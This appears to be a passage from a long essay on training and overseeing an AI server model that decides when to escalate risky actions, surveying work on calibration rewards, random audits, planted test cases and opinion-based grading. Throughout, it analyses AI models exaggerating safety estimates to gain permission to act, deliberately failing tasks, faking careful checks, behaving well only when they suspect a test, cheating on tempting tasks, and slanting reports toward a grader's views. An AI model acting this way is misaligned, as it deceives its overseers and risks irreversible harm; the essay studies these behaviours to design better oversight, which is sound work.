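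Damani and colleagues confirmed the danger with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training with the logarithmic score, it gave an invalid answer almost every time. After training with squared error, it kept guessing and was right 34.4 per cent of the time. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not resort to invalid answers, and its accuracy was only slightly lower than with squared error (59.5 against 62.1 per cent).

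The logarithmic rule, which handles rare harms better, is therefore also riskier to combine with a reward for results. A developer could limit the risk by capping the logarithmic loss and giving a larger reward for correct answers. If the model can only state probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, a reward of about 7 for a correct answer satisfies the condition that Damani and colleagues derive.

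Their main experiment used squared error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would have to notice missing evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. Calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

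| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Right 1, abstain 0.5, wrong 0 | 62.1% | 31 | 54% | 35 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

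Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse on the unfamiliar sets, while the combined reward roughly halved the calibration error there with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA. In a similar experiment with mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 26 to 10 points at nearly the same accuracy. The reward for abstaining helped much less. Damani and colleagues explain that it teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. The comparison is a little unfair to the model trained with this reward, because they had to forbid it to abstain to measure its confidence.

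These are large improvements, but a 21-point error on unfamiliar tasks is still too big for a threshold of 75 per cent, let alone 99.9. Even on HotpotQA, the trained model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in only 69 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

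### Should the model learn the costs?

One argument for including the costs in training is that they would focus the model's learning on spotting bad deletions, which matters if a bad deletion is far worse than an unneeded question.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this intuition on two kinds of image classifier. One diagnoses diseases from chest X-rays, and the other sorts small photographs from the CIFAR benchmark into categories. In most of the tests, they picked one category, such as pneumonia, and treated failing to recognise it as 99 times as costly as a false alarm. They trained one version of each classifier with these costs in its loss. They trained the other version without them and converted its probabilities afterwards. With two categories, the conversion turns a probability r of pneumonia into

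99r / (99r + 1 − r)

so that a 1 per cent chance becomes 50 per cent. Autor and colleagues then judged both versions by the cost-weighted loss, which only the first had trained to minimise.

The second version still did better on average in every test. Its cost-weighted loss was 7 per cent lower for pneumonia, 15 per cent lower for maple trees and 27 per cent lower for cats. In all but one test, the worst of its five runs did better than the best run of the version trained with the costs. The effect on decisions was smaller. A cost-weighted measure of correct diagnoses rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and didn't change for two of the other lung and heart conditions.

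Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two incentives. Weighting the loss gives a classifier the right incentive when it chooses an answer, because it should report pneumonia even when the chance is small. But the weighting also weakens its incentive to learn. Under the conversion above, a 10 per cent chance becomes 92 per cent and a 50 per cent chance becomes 99 per cent, so a classifier that can't tell these patients apart has only a slightly higher loss. According to Gans's curvature formula, the weighting divides the incentive to refine an estimate at risk r by 1 + 98r, compared with a risk close to zero. This halves the incentive at a risk of 1 per cent and cuts it to about a fiftieth at 50 per cent.

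Leaving the costs out of training worked better even for pneumonia, which appeared in only about 0.3 per cent of Autor and colleagues' training images. The argument might have failed for such a rare condition, because under the formula the weighting preserves the incentive to distinguish among very small risks, and Autor and colleagues accept that it can even strengthen learning at extreme probabilities. The result is decent evidence for training the risk estimate separately from setting the threshold even when the harm is rare, although it comes from labelled images and not from a language model trained by reward.

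Another explanation is that weighting some images 99 times as heavily makes training depend on a handful of examples, which adds noise. Autor and colleagues reject a related explanation because the unweighted classifiers did worse when their probabilities were left unconverted. That reply seems weak, since unconverted probabilities don't reflect the costs and would score badly whatever the reason for the main result. Either explanation supports training the risk estimate and setting the escalation threshold separately.

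Gans generalises the finding in a theorem about events that either happen or don't. The theorem treats training as a choice of how finely to sort cases by risk, where finer sorting is harder because data and model capacity are limited. Suppose the server model, trained without costs in its loss, learns to sort deletions into two equally large groups with risks of 5 and 55 per cent. If a mistaken deletion costs 4 and asking costs 1, the model acts on the first group and asks about the second, for an average cost of 0.60. If including costs in the loss weakens the incentive to learn, the model may instead learn groups with risks of 28 and 32 per cent. Both are above the 25 per cent threshold for asking, so it asks about every deletion, at an average cost of 1. Changing the threshold later can't separate the 5 per cent risks from the 55 per cent risks, because the model never learned to tell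 them apart.

A user can ignore an unneeded distinction, so finer sorting never makes the best decision worse. The theorem therefore holds for every later decision and every set of costs, but only if two conditions are met. First, building in the costs must reduce the benefit of finer sorting during training, which depends on how the developer scales the weights. Second, the two trained models must be rankable by fineness, which they aren't if each distinguishes cases that the other groups together.

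The theorem also assumes that whoever receives the estimate uses it correctly and without effort. Gans cites a 2023 study in which radiologists often overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, even though they knew the predictions were well calibrated. If the extra detail in an estimate is worth less than the attention it takes to use, a cruder output that already accounts for the consequences of errors can lead to better decisions. This objection doesn't affect the server model's decision to escalate, because code applies the threshold. It does apply when an engineer opens a ticket marked "risk 3.2 per cent" and has to decide how to respond.

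The engineer's own knowledge also affects what the model should be good at. In *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, Bryan and Gans (2026) point out that people combine an AI's predictions with their own checks and other evidence, and find that maximising the model's average accuracy is generally the wrong goal. Suppose one server model judges 95 per cent of software updates correctly but only 75 per cent of deletions, while another judges 80 per cent of each correctly. If both kinds of ticket are equally common, the first model is more accurate on average. However, the second is more useful to an engineer who can spot a bad update at a glance but knows nothing about the old snapshots being deleted.

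*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasts judged by squared error. It describes a rule for improving on the human's forecast by adding only the part of the AI's forecast that the human's doesn't already predict. A developer who scores the server model against outcomes alone ignores what the engineer already knows.

### What a poor estimate can cost

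*Knowing When to Ask for Help* sets an upper limit on the damage from poor estimates. If the threshold follows from the costs, the average extra cost per decision is at most

c_w × (average distance between the estimated and the true probability)

where c_w is again the cost of a wrong action. The proof is short. A poor estimate does harm only if it falls on the other side of the threshold from the truth. The truth is then closer to the threshold than to the estimate, and each percentage point between the truth and the threshold costs one hundredth of c_w. With a c_w of 4, estimates that are off by 5 points on average can waste at most 0.2 per ticket, or a fifth of a question.

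Nobody can observe the true probability, so the paper also uses the squared-error score to put a limit on the extra loss. That loss is at most c_w times the square root of the gap between the model's score and the best score achievable with the same evidence. This is a reason to train on that score, but it offers little reassurance about rare harms. If a wrong deletion is as bad as 500 questions, a gap of only 0.00008 still allows an extra loss of about 4.5 questions per decision. In the earlier example, where the model estimated a 1 per cent risk at 0.1 per cent, the actual extra loss was four questions.

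Both limits apply only at the threshold that the costs imply. The paper withdraws an earlier claim that the first limit holds at any threshold and gives a counterexample. In it, the costs imply a threshold of 75 per cent, but the developer sets it at 50. If the model then estimates 51 per cent when the true figure is 49, the decision wastes 0.26 of the cost of an error, although the estimate is off by only 2 points.

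Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful either. The server model in the earlier example was right half the time on 70 hard tickets and 95 per cent of the time on 30 easy ones. If it stated its overall average of 63.5 per cent on every ticket, it would be perfectly calibrated, but it would ask about all 100 tickets and waste 0.24 on each. The squared-error score does penalise this, with an average loss of 0.232 for the constant estimate and 0.189 for a model that states 50 per cent on the hard tickets and 95 per cent on the easy ones.

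*Knowing When to Ask for Help* argues that improving the estimate matters more than improving the rule that uses it. In its simulation, overall accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the cases that a junior agent would get wrong gave off the same signals as its successes. The agent also escalated 37 per cent of cases instead of 47, so a developer watching the escalation rate might have thought the agent was improving. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the simulation was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions. A first test with two Qwen coding models confirmed two of the paper's three predictions, including that handing over midway through an answer works better than checking the finished answer at the same cost.

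### When the model gains from its own estimate

The proofs for scoring rules assume that the score is the only thing the model gains from its estimate. But the estimate also determines whether the model may act. If acting can earn a reward for a closed ticket, the model can get more total reward by exaggerating how safe the action is.

Suppose the model estimates a 65 per cent chance of being right, and the threshold is 75. Reporting 75 adds 0.01 to its expected squared-error loss and lets it act for a chance at a ticket reward of 1. In general, exaggerating raises the model's total expected reward whenever the square of the misstatement is smaller than the expected reward for acting. If that expected reward is 0.25, the model can gain by exaggerating by almost 50 percentage points. The incentive to misreport is even stronger when harms are rare. Reporting a deletion's 1 per cent risk as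 0.2 per cent, to meet a limit of 0.2, adds only 0.00006 to the expected loss under squared error and 0.008 under the logarithmic score, so almost any reward for closing the ticket outweighs the penalty.

This conclusion comes from arithmetic, not an experiment. The closest evidence is from models that Damani and colleagues trained, which learned to fail deliberately. Those models changed their answers to fit their estimates, whereas the server model would change its estimate to get permission to act. In both cases, training finds the easiest way to get a high reward.

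The developer can avoid the problem by ensuring that no reward depends on whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold. Che and colleagues' method does this during training, when the model acts on every ticket regardless of the probability it reports. The problem returns if the developer continues training on live tickets, where the threshold applies.

A second model that gets no reward for closed tickets could estimate the risk instead. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a separate model had a calibration error of 7 points on HotpotQA, close to the combined method's 3, but this approach requires the developer to train and run two large models. The second model also has to read what the first model wrote. If the first model is rewarded whenever its plan passes the check and the ticket closes, training will favour plans that make deletions sound harmless.

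Both arrangements still need outcomes to score the estimates against. Damani and colleagues used questions with known answers, Autor and colleagues used labelled images, and *Knowing When to Ask for Help* requires a record of which of the junior agent's answers were right. The server model's developer often has no record of whether escalating a ticket or deleting a snapshot was right. The developer could score estimates only for restarts and updates, whose results arrive quickly, and hope that good calibration carries over to deletions. The 21-point error on unfamiliar questions suggests it would carry over only in part.

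## Random audits, planted cases and harms that escalation prevented

A developer needs outcomes to train and check a model's risk estimates. When the model escalates a ticket instead of acting, nobody sees what the action would have done, so the developer has no outcomes for the escalated tickets, which are probably the riskier ones.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is supposed to improve. Criminal courts have the same problem, because a judge can find out whether a defendant would have returned for trial only by releasing the defendant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the judge may have acted on information missing from the records. It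 cites a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues among earlier work on the problem.

Engineers also have information that the log lacks. Suppose 100 deletions look identical in the log, 30 of them would destroy something important, and the model escalates them all. The engineer remembers the tax inspection, blocks 25 of the 30 and approves the other 75 deletions, 5 of which go wrong. A model that learns from the approved deletions will estimate the risk at about 7 per cent, but the risk of deleting without asking is 30 per cent. If the penalty is 4 for a wrong action and 1 for a question, the model should ask whenever the risk exceeds 25 per cent, so the low estimate would teach it to stop asking.

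If engineers always block a certain kind of deletion, the developer never sees what happens when one goes ahead. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that a model can then only extrapolate from other cases, perhaps wrongly, and that the usual statistical corrections assume every case had some chance of ending up in the data.

### Letting a random few go ahead

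The developer can create that chance deliberately. It picks some escalated tickets at random, carries out the action the model would have taken on its own, and records what happens. It can do this on a simulated copy of the servers, or on the real ones where a mistake would do little harm.

Suppose the model escalates 1,000 tickets, the developer replays 50 of them, and 10 replays end in harm. An estimated 20 per cent of the escalations therefore prevented a harm. The standard error is about 6 percentage points (the square root of 0.2 × 0.8/50), which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 31 per cent.

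The other 800 questions may still have been justified, because whether the model should ask depends on how likely harm was beforehand. With a penalty of 4 for each harm and 1 for each question, acting on all 1,000 tickets would have led to a total penalty of about 800, compared with 1,000 for asking. So the model seems to ask a little too often, but a true risk of 25 per cent, at which asking breaks even, is well within the estimate's range of uncertainty. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 400 replays. The average may also combine very safe and very dangerous tickets, so the developer should group the replays by the model's stated risk.

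The developer can replay some kinds of ticket more often than others if it weights each replayed ticket by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the 1,000 escalations consist of 900 restarts, of which the developer replays one in 30, and 100 deletions, of which it replays one in five. It finds 3 harmful restarts among the 30 it replays and 7 harmful deletions among the 20. The raw count is again 10 harms in 50 replays. But each harmful restart stands for 30 tickets and each harmful deletion for five, so the estimate is 90 + 35 = 125 harms, or 12.5 per cent of the escalations.

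The replays can give a less noisy estimate if the developer already has a rough risk estimate for every ticket. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses a method of this kind for data labelling. It starts with a model's prediction for every case and uses the sampled cases only to correct those predictions, with the same weights. If the predictions are good, the corrections are small and the final estimate is less noisy. In the paper's simplest case, the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. If the expected squared error is four times as large for deletions as for restarts, the developer should replay deletions twice as often.

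Sampling dangerous cases on live systems is still unacceptable. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 escalations would have destroyed the only copy of some records. Letting 5 per cent of escalations go ahead would then destroy records about once in every 2,000 escalations. The developer could reduce the chance of a deletion going ahead to one in 1,000, but each harmful deletion that did go ahead would then count as 1,000 in the estimate, which would almost always be zero and occasionally be far too high.

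Dangerous cases therefore have to be simulated. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. When the task involves tools, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that forecasts from replayed conversations got the direction of change right for 12 of 13 kinds of behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of more than 1.5, compared with 7 for forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts.

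Those forecasts concern a model's actions, which are easier to simulate than their later consequences. A copy of the company's servers will show that a restart crashed the website, but it will include a tax inspector's request for the snapshots two years later only if the simulation's designers thought to add it. OpenAI faces a similar gap with its own safeguards, since blocking an action limits what its researchers can learn about how the model would have behaved without the block.

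### How many cases to audit

Replays deal with the tickets that the model escalated. To find missed escalations, the developer has to look at the tickets on which the model acted alone, and auditing those tickets catches more of them. In an audit, an engineer might spend half an hour with the log, the files and a telephone, finding out whether the model should have escalated.

Let g be what the model gains, on average, by skipping an escalation that it should have made. If the developer audits such cases with probability a and subtracts a penalty P whenever it finds one, skipping doesn't pay as long as

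a × P ≥ g

The idea comes from the economics of crime. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Gary Becker's 1968 argument that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment.

Suppose the system earns 0.1 more on average when it skips a question to the engineer, because some tickets stay open while the engineer is busy. A developer that caps penalties at 1 must then audit one in ten of the tickets the system handles alone to offset this gain. For 10,000 such tickets, that means 1,000 audits, or 500 hours of an engineer's time at half an hour each. If the auditor recognises only 80 per cent of missed escalations, the rate rises to one in eight.

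Becker's reasoning suggests a cheaper scheme with fewer audits and harsher penalties. A penalty of 10 and an audit rate of 1 per cent satisfy the formula equally well. A person who is told about the penalty can change their behaviour before anybody audits them, but a model in training learns mostly from the rewards it receives, and at a 1 per cent rate few of those reflect an audit.

If 1 per cent of attempts are audited and GRPO uses groups of eight, 92 per cent of groups (0.99 to the eighth power) contain no audited attempt. The model learns nothing about judgement from these groups, but it still learns to skip questions, because skipping earns 0.1 more than asking within them.

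Rare audits with large penalties do not work under GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards. In a group with no audited attempt, the rescaling gives a reward difference of 0.1 the same effect as a difference of 10. When one attempt in eight is penalised, a huge penalty has no more effect than a small one. Suppose half the attempts on a ticket skip a question that the model should have asked. The developer would have to audit about a quarter of them before training stopped favouring the skip, however large the penalty. Without the rescaling, the original formula holds on average, but the penalties produce a few very large updates, which make training erratic.

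A developer can also get more from each audit by choosing which cases to inspect. The economist Dye studied costly inspection in 1986 and found that, under certain assumptions, the best contract has a very simple inspection policy. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to a customer who buys text from an AI company and can't see whether the company used a cheaper model. The customer first gets a cheap, coarse signal of quality, such as the length of the answer, and then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection.

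The best contract can be computed efficiently when the company has only a few models to choose from, or when the two evaluations are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model used. In general, even finding a contract that comes within a constant factor of the best one is computationally intractable. The cost of inspection can also cancel the whole benefit of using a better model. In one example, the better model costs the company 1 more to run and earns the customer 2, but proving that the company used it costs another 1, so the customer gains nothing.

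For the server model, the coarse signal could be whether the log shows that it opened the files before deleting them. Suppose it made 1,000 deletions on its own. In 900 cases it opened the files first, and 2 per cent of those deletions were wrong. In the other 100 it deleted the files unread, and 30 per cent were wrong. Auditing 100 deletions at random would uncover about 5 mistakes, while auditing the 100 unread ones would uncover 30.

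That is a big improvement for finding mistakes, but it is not enough to deter them. If the developer never audits deletions whose files the model opened, the model can learn to open a file, ignore its contents and delete it anyway. With g = 0.1 and penalties capped at 1, the developer still has to audit one in ten of the apparently careful deletions, which adds 90 audits.

Saig and colleagues also considered random inspection and found an extreme case of Becker's reasoning. If the customer can promise unlimited payments, it can keep raising the payment that follows a successful inspection while inspecting less and less, until inspection costs almost nothing. There is then no best contract, because any contract can be improved by inspecting slightly less often and raising the payment. They consider this unrealistic, and show that a best contract exists if the payment after an inspection can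 never exceed the payment without one. Capping the model's penalties has much the same effect, because the developer can no longer keep raising them to make up for fewer audits.

### Keeping the inspectors attentive

So far the auditor has been a conscientious engineer. But if the server model is right 99 times in 100, an engineer who approves everything without reading it will also be right 99 times in 100.

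Yin and colleagues prove that paying a human checker for accuracy can't cheaply motivate careful checking when an AI is rarely wrong. In their model, the AI's output is wrong with probability p, and the checker chooses how much effort e to make. Effort is burdensome, but more of it makes the checker more likely to catch an error. The employer sees only whether the final result is correct. Effort improves the checker's accuracy only when the AI is wrong, so the expected reward for effort shrinks as p falls.

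In their simple illustration, the AI errs with probability p, and the checker catches an error with probability e, at an effort cost of e²/2. If each correct result pays R, the checker chooses e = p × R. To get the checker to catch half of the errors, the employer has to pay 0.5/p per correct result, which is 5 when the AI errs one time in ten, 50 at one in a hundred and 500 at one in a thousand. The required payment therefore rises as the AI errs less often. Bastani and Cachon described this paradox in 2025, and Yin and colleagues call it incentive collapse.

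Their more general theorem covers any payment rule that depends only on correctness and never pays less for more correct results. Such rules include spot checks on questions with known answers and bonuses for agreeing with other checkers. Under all of them, the necessary payment grows without limit as p approaches zero. For complicated rules, however, the theorem only guarantees growth with the logarithm of 1/p, which is slow. It therefore shows that the payment eventually becomes unaffordable, but not that this happens at the error rates of real systems. It also assumes that the checker cares only about pay and effort, which isn't true of many engineers.

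The employer can remedy this by deliberately replacing the AI's output with a wrong one in a random share ρ of tasks and paying a bonus b to a checker who corrects it. In the simple example, the checker then chooses e = ρ × b, which no longer depends on p. With mistakes planted in 5 per cent of tasks and a bonus of 10, the checker again catches half of all errors, at an average cost of 0.25 per task however reliable the AI becomes.

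Yin and colleagues suggest altering correct outputs or reusing genuine AI mistakes that people corrected earlier. Checkers can hardly recognise a reused mistake without doing the checking the bonus is meant to encourage. In experiments on survey and protein data, their full method, which also chooses which cases to label, cost roughly 70 to 80 per cent less for the same precision. But the experiments calculated the checkers' effort from the formula above, so they don't show how real people would respond.

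A second AI model could do the inspecting instead, but it needs incentives too. Agarwal and colleagues model a solver that can behave well or badly and an auditor that decides whether to check it, and training changes both. The auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches and loses some reward for each false alarm and for every audit it runs. The solver gains Ω by behaving badly and loses D if an audit catches it.

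If the solver always behaved well, auditing would be a waste and the auditor would stop. If the auditor stopped, bad behaviour would pay. The only balance point lies in between, where

share of good behaviour = (catch reward − audit cost)/(catch reward + false alarm penalty)

audit rate = Ω/D

The penalty on the solver, D, appears only in the second formula, so a harsher penalty reduces the number of audits but does not change the amount of bad behaviour at the balance point. With Ω = 0.1 and D = 1, the auditor checks one case in ten, as in the earlier calculation, and doubling D halves the audit rate. To get better behaviour, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. With a catch reward of 1, an audit cost of 0.2 and a false alarm penalty of 0.2, the solver behaves well 67 per cent of the time. Raising the catch reward to 4 increases this to 90 per cent.

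Planted mistakes would help here as well, because they give the auditor something to catch even when the solver behaves perfectly, although Agarwal and colleagues don't test this. To keep auditing worthwhile, about 10 per cent of cases would need a planted mistake if the catch reward were 4, and a third would need one if it were 1.

The balance point is also unstable, so in training the two models may cycle around it without settling. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a separate program that switches among eight sets of rewards during training, based on how well the pair has recently performed. They tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a test meant to expose a bug. The share of tasks with a wrong solution fell from 62 to 29 per cent, while with fixed rewards it stayed at about 60 per cent.

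On a separate set of programming tasks, the changing rewards again produced fewer wrong solutions than a fixed reward for correctness (57 against 84 per cent), but the solver declined to answer more often and solved fewer tasks overall. Each result comes from a single training run. A more serious limitation is that the program adjusting the rewards relied on tests that showed whether the code was right, and no such tests exist for judgements about risk or escalation.

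### Bonuses with and without verification

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, asks what happens when an agent gets a bonus for success that nobody verifies. The comparison, published in November 2026, is a computer simulation. No language model took part in it. A program worked through streams of 3,000 imaginary tasks under different incentive schemes, 20 times for each scheme:

| Scheme | Tasks completed | Share of claimed successes that were false | Cost per task |
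|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% | 0.322 |
| Bonus for claiming success | 54.7% | 33.3% | 0.322 |
| Bonus for verified success, plus a basic budget and rewards for long service | 63.2% | 14.8% | 0.524 |

The unverified bonus brought no improvement. The verified bonus came with more completed tasks and fewer false claims, but checking every task was so expensive that value per unit of cost fell from 7.09 to 5.06. A developer who verifies every ticket could likewise spend more on checking than the better judgement is worth.

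The comparison can't show how real agents respond to incentives, because Su programmed the response using a formula in which stronger verification directly increases the agent's return to effort. The third scheme also changed several things at once, so its better results can't be attributed to verification alone. In a separate experiment Su ran with two real language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. If that holds more widely, telling the server model that audits exist will have little effect, and the audits will have to affect its training.

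### Cases whose answer the developer already knows

With a planted case, the developer knows the right answer in advance and doesn't have to pay for an audit to find it afterwards. For example, the developer might rebuild the snapshot ticket on a simulated server and put the only copy of the tax records among the files. If the model deletes the records without asking, the developer knows it should have escalated and can penalise it.

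Designers hope that what the model learns on planted tickets carries over to real ones. Suppose the model can't tell them apart, and a missed escalation adds 0.1 to its reward on a real ticket but subtracts 1 on a planted one. If s is the planted share of tickets that need escalation, the model gains nothing on average by failing to escalate when s × 1 is at least (1 − s) × 0.1, so s must be at least about 9 per cent.

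Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse a harder case, in which an AI may already have goals that conflict with the developer's. The developer can't punish the AI, but can test it before deciding whether to deploy it. If such an AI recognises the tests, it will behave well in them and badly afterwards. The developer therefore wipes the AI's memory between tests and makes the real task look like another test.

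Such an AI has to behave well with the same probability, γ, every time, because it never knows where it is. Suppose the developer deploys it only if it passes all N tests. Good behaviour in the real task costs the AI 1, bad behaviour earns it R, and never being deployed earns it nothing. Its expected payoff is

γ^N × (R × (1 − γ) − γ)

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is what it can expect once deployed. The payoff is highest at

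γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

Even an AI that gains nine times as much from behaving badly as it loses from behaving well will never behave well more than 90 per cent of the time, because beyond that point it would gain nothing from being deployed. With 10 tests, it behaves well 82 per cent of the time and has a 13 per cent chance of passing them all. With 100 tests, it behaves well 89 per cent of the time, but its chance of passing them all falls to about one in 100,000.

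Adding tests eventually exposes almost every AI with conflicting goals. An AI that passes them will often still behave well once deployed, because it can't rule out that it is being tested. Chen and colleagues call these the screening and disciplining effects.

Chen and colleagues assume that an AI that shares the developer's goals always chooses the right action, but a server model that shares those goals will still sometimes misjudge a risk. If it has a 99 per cent chance of handling each planted ticket correctly, it has only a 37 per cent chance of handling 100 without a mistake. A developer who insists on a perfect record will therefore reject most good models along with the bad ones. Allowing a few failures would keep more of the good models but also let more bad ones through.

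The assumption that the AI can't recognise tests is also strong, and Chen and colleagues relax it by letting the AI see clues about whether a task is real. Their screening result still holds, even if the clues are quite accurate, as long as every clue that can appear in real use also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability.

This is reassuring in principle, but it can require thousands of tests. Suppose only one planted ticket in a thousand is as convincing as a real one, and the model behaves perfectly whenever it notices a flaw in a planted ticket. A hundred tests would then have a 90 per cent chance of including no convincing ticket. The developer would need about 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

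### Models that recognise tests

Current models do notice such flaws. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Training on results may be part of the reason. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or monitored as reinforcement learning on capabilities continued.

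*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test with how they responded in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, although one might expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it. Responding to such warnings is close to the decision the server model faces when a log suggests that somebody still needs a file.

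Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at 10 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

The models' behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. They respected warnings 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test measured this, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought it measured whether they could resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen confirmed this with an experiment in which telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved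 their scores substantially in opposite directions.

The pairing of test cases with real ones is only approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample, but the experiment makes the explanation fairly convincing. The explanation also means that a planted ticket can mislead in either direction. A server model will ask if it takes the snapshot ticket for a test of caution, and will delete if it thinks the test is whether it can finish a job without help. Neither reaction is good evidence of how it handles ordinary tickets. Developers could still use planted tickets to compare two versions of the server model, even if the absolute scores are wrong, because OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to do better in production too.

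A small experiment on Anthropic's models found the more familiar pattern, in which a model cheats less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous writer peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence saying it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the other deliberately tempting tasks, but it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with accidental flaws.

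This doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added sentence told the model roughly what the test was measuring. The experiment was a couple of days' work on very few tasks, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the pattern holds, planted cases would make a model look more careful than it is, and adding more wouldn't help unless they became harder to spot.

Training also needs more planted cases if the model recognises some of them and learns separate habits for those, because only the unrecognised ones then affect how it treats real tickets. If it recognised 57 per cent, the lowest figure in OpenAI's comparison, the necessary share of planted cases would rise from 9 to 19 per cent. At 84 per cent, it would rise to 38 per cent. Su similarly warns that a predictable audit is practically useless against an agent that games its reward.

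Developers can improve planted cases by making them from real material. According to Business Standard, Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on internal transcripts and adds realistic infrastructure. OpenAI replays conversations for the same purpose. A small inconsistency in a simulated tool's response can still reveal the test, and an environment that is realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next.

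The server model's developer could collect old tickets on which somebody deleted files and later regretted it, restore the servers to their earlier state and give the model the same tickets. The model would find it hard to recognise them as tests, and the developer would already know the right answers. But the collection would leave out deletions whose damage nobody has noticed yet and disasters that a timely question prevented.

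## Grading judgement by human or model opinion

Old tickets and inspections can't show whether the server model was right to ask before restarting a database at noon. The developer can ask the engineer on call for her opinion and base the reward on it. Random errors in her opinions do little harm, but the model learns her biases.

### Paying for agreement

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) analysed this problem in firms. A supervisor wants a worker to investigate something but can compare the worker's findings only with her own rough opinion. If she pays for agreement, the worker has a reason to investigate, because good findings and her opinion both tend towards the truth. But the worker also has a reason to find out what she thinks and report that instead.

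An example with invented numbers shows how much information this can destroy. Suppose the engineer and the server model each estimate how dangerous a deletion is. The engineer's estimate has an error variance of 3. The model has read the files, so its estimate has an error variance of only 1. The model can also guess the engineer's estimate from her earlier comments, with an error variance of 1. The errors are independent, nobody knows anything else about the danger, and the model's reward falls with the squared distance between its report and the engineer's estimate.

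The model's best report is therefore its best prediction of what the engineer thinks. Its own finding predicts her estimate with an error variance of 1 + 3 = 4, while her comments predict it with a variance of 1. The best prediction weights each in inverse proportion to its variance, which puts 20 per cent on the model's finding and 80 per cent on her comments. If the files suggest a danger of 8 and her comments suggest 3, the model reports

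0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4

An engineer who takes such reports at face value gets an error variance of 2.6, only slightly better than the 3 of her own estimate. If she knew exactly how the model shades its reports, she could subtract 80 per cent of her own estimate from the report and divide the rest by 0.2. This would give her the model's finding plus four times the model's error about her view, so the error variance would be 1 + 16 = 17, compared with 1 for an honest report.

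| Error variance of the model's idea of her view | Weight on its own finding | Error variance of the finding she can recover |
|---|---|---|
| No idea at all | 100% | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | 2 |
| 4 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 20% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 161 |

Training moves the model down this table, since it learns more about the engineer's opinions from every graded ticket. In *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that a boss in this economic model should hide her opinion until the last possible moment. Real bosses usually do the opposite, and Hanson suspects that they want to look good to their own superiors by having subordinates who agree with them. A developer can stop the engineer from commenting in advance, but the model can't train on her grades without learning her opinion.

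Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. A developer who did the same would remove the model's incentive to slant its reports, but also its incentive to open the files. Nyman and Cummins, in *Information Management in Rank-Order Tournaments*, found that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives later. Both conditions could easily hold for the snapshots if the engineer is sure that old files are clutter and if the tax inspection is two years away.

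### Feedback from someone who sees only part of the work

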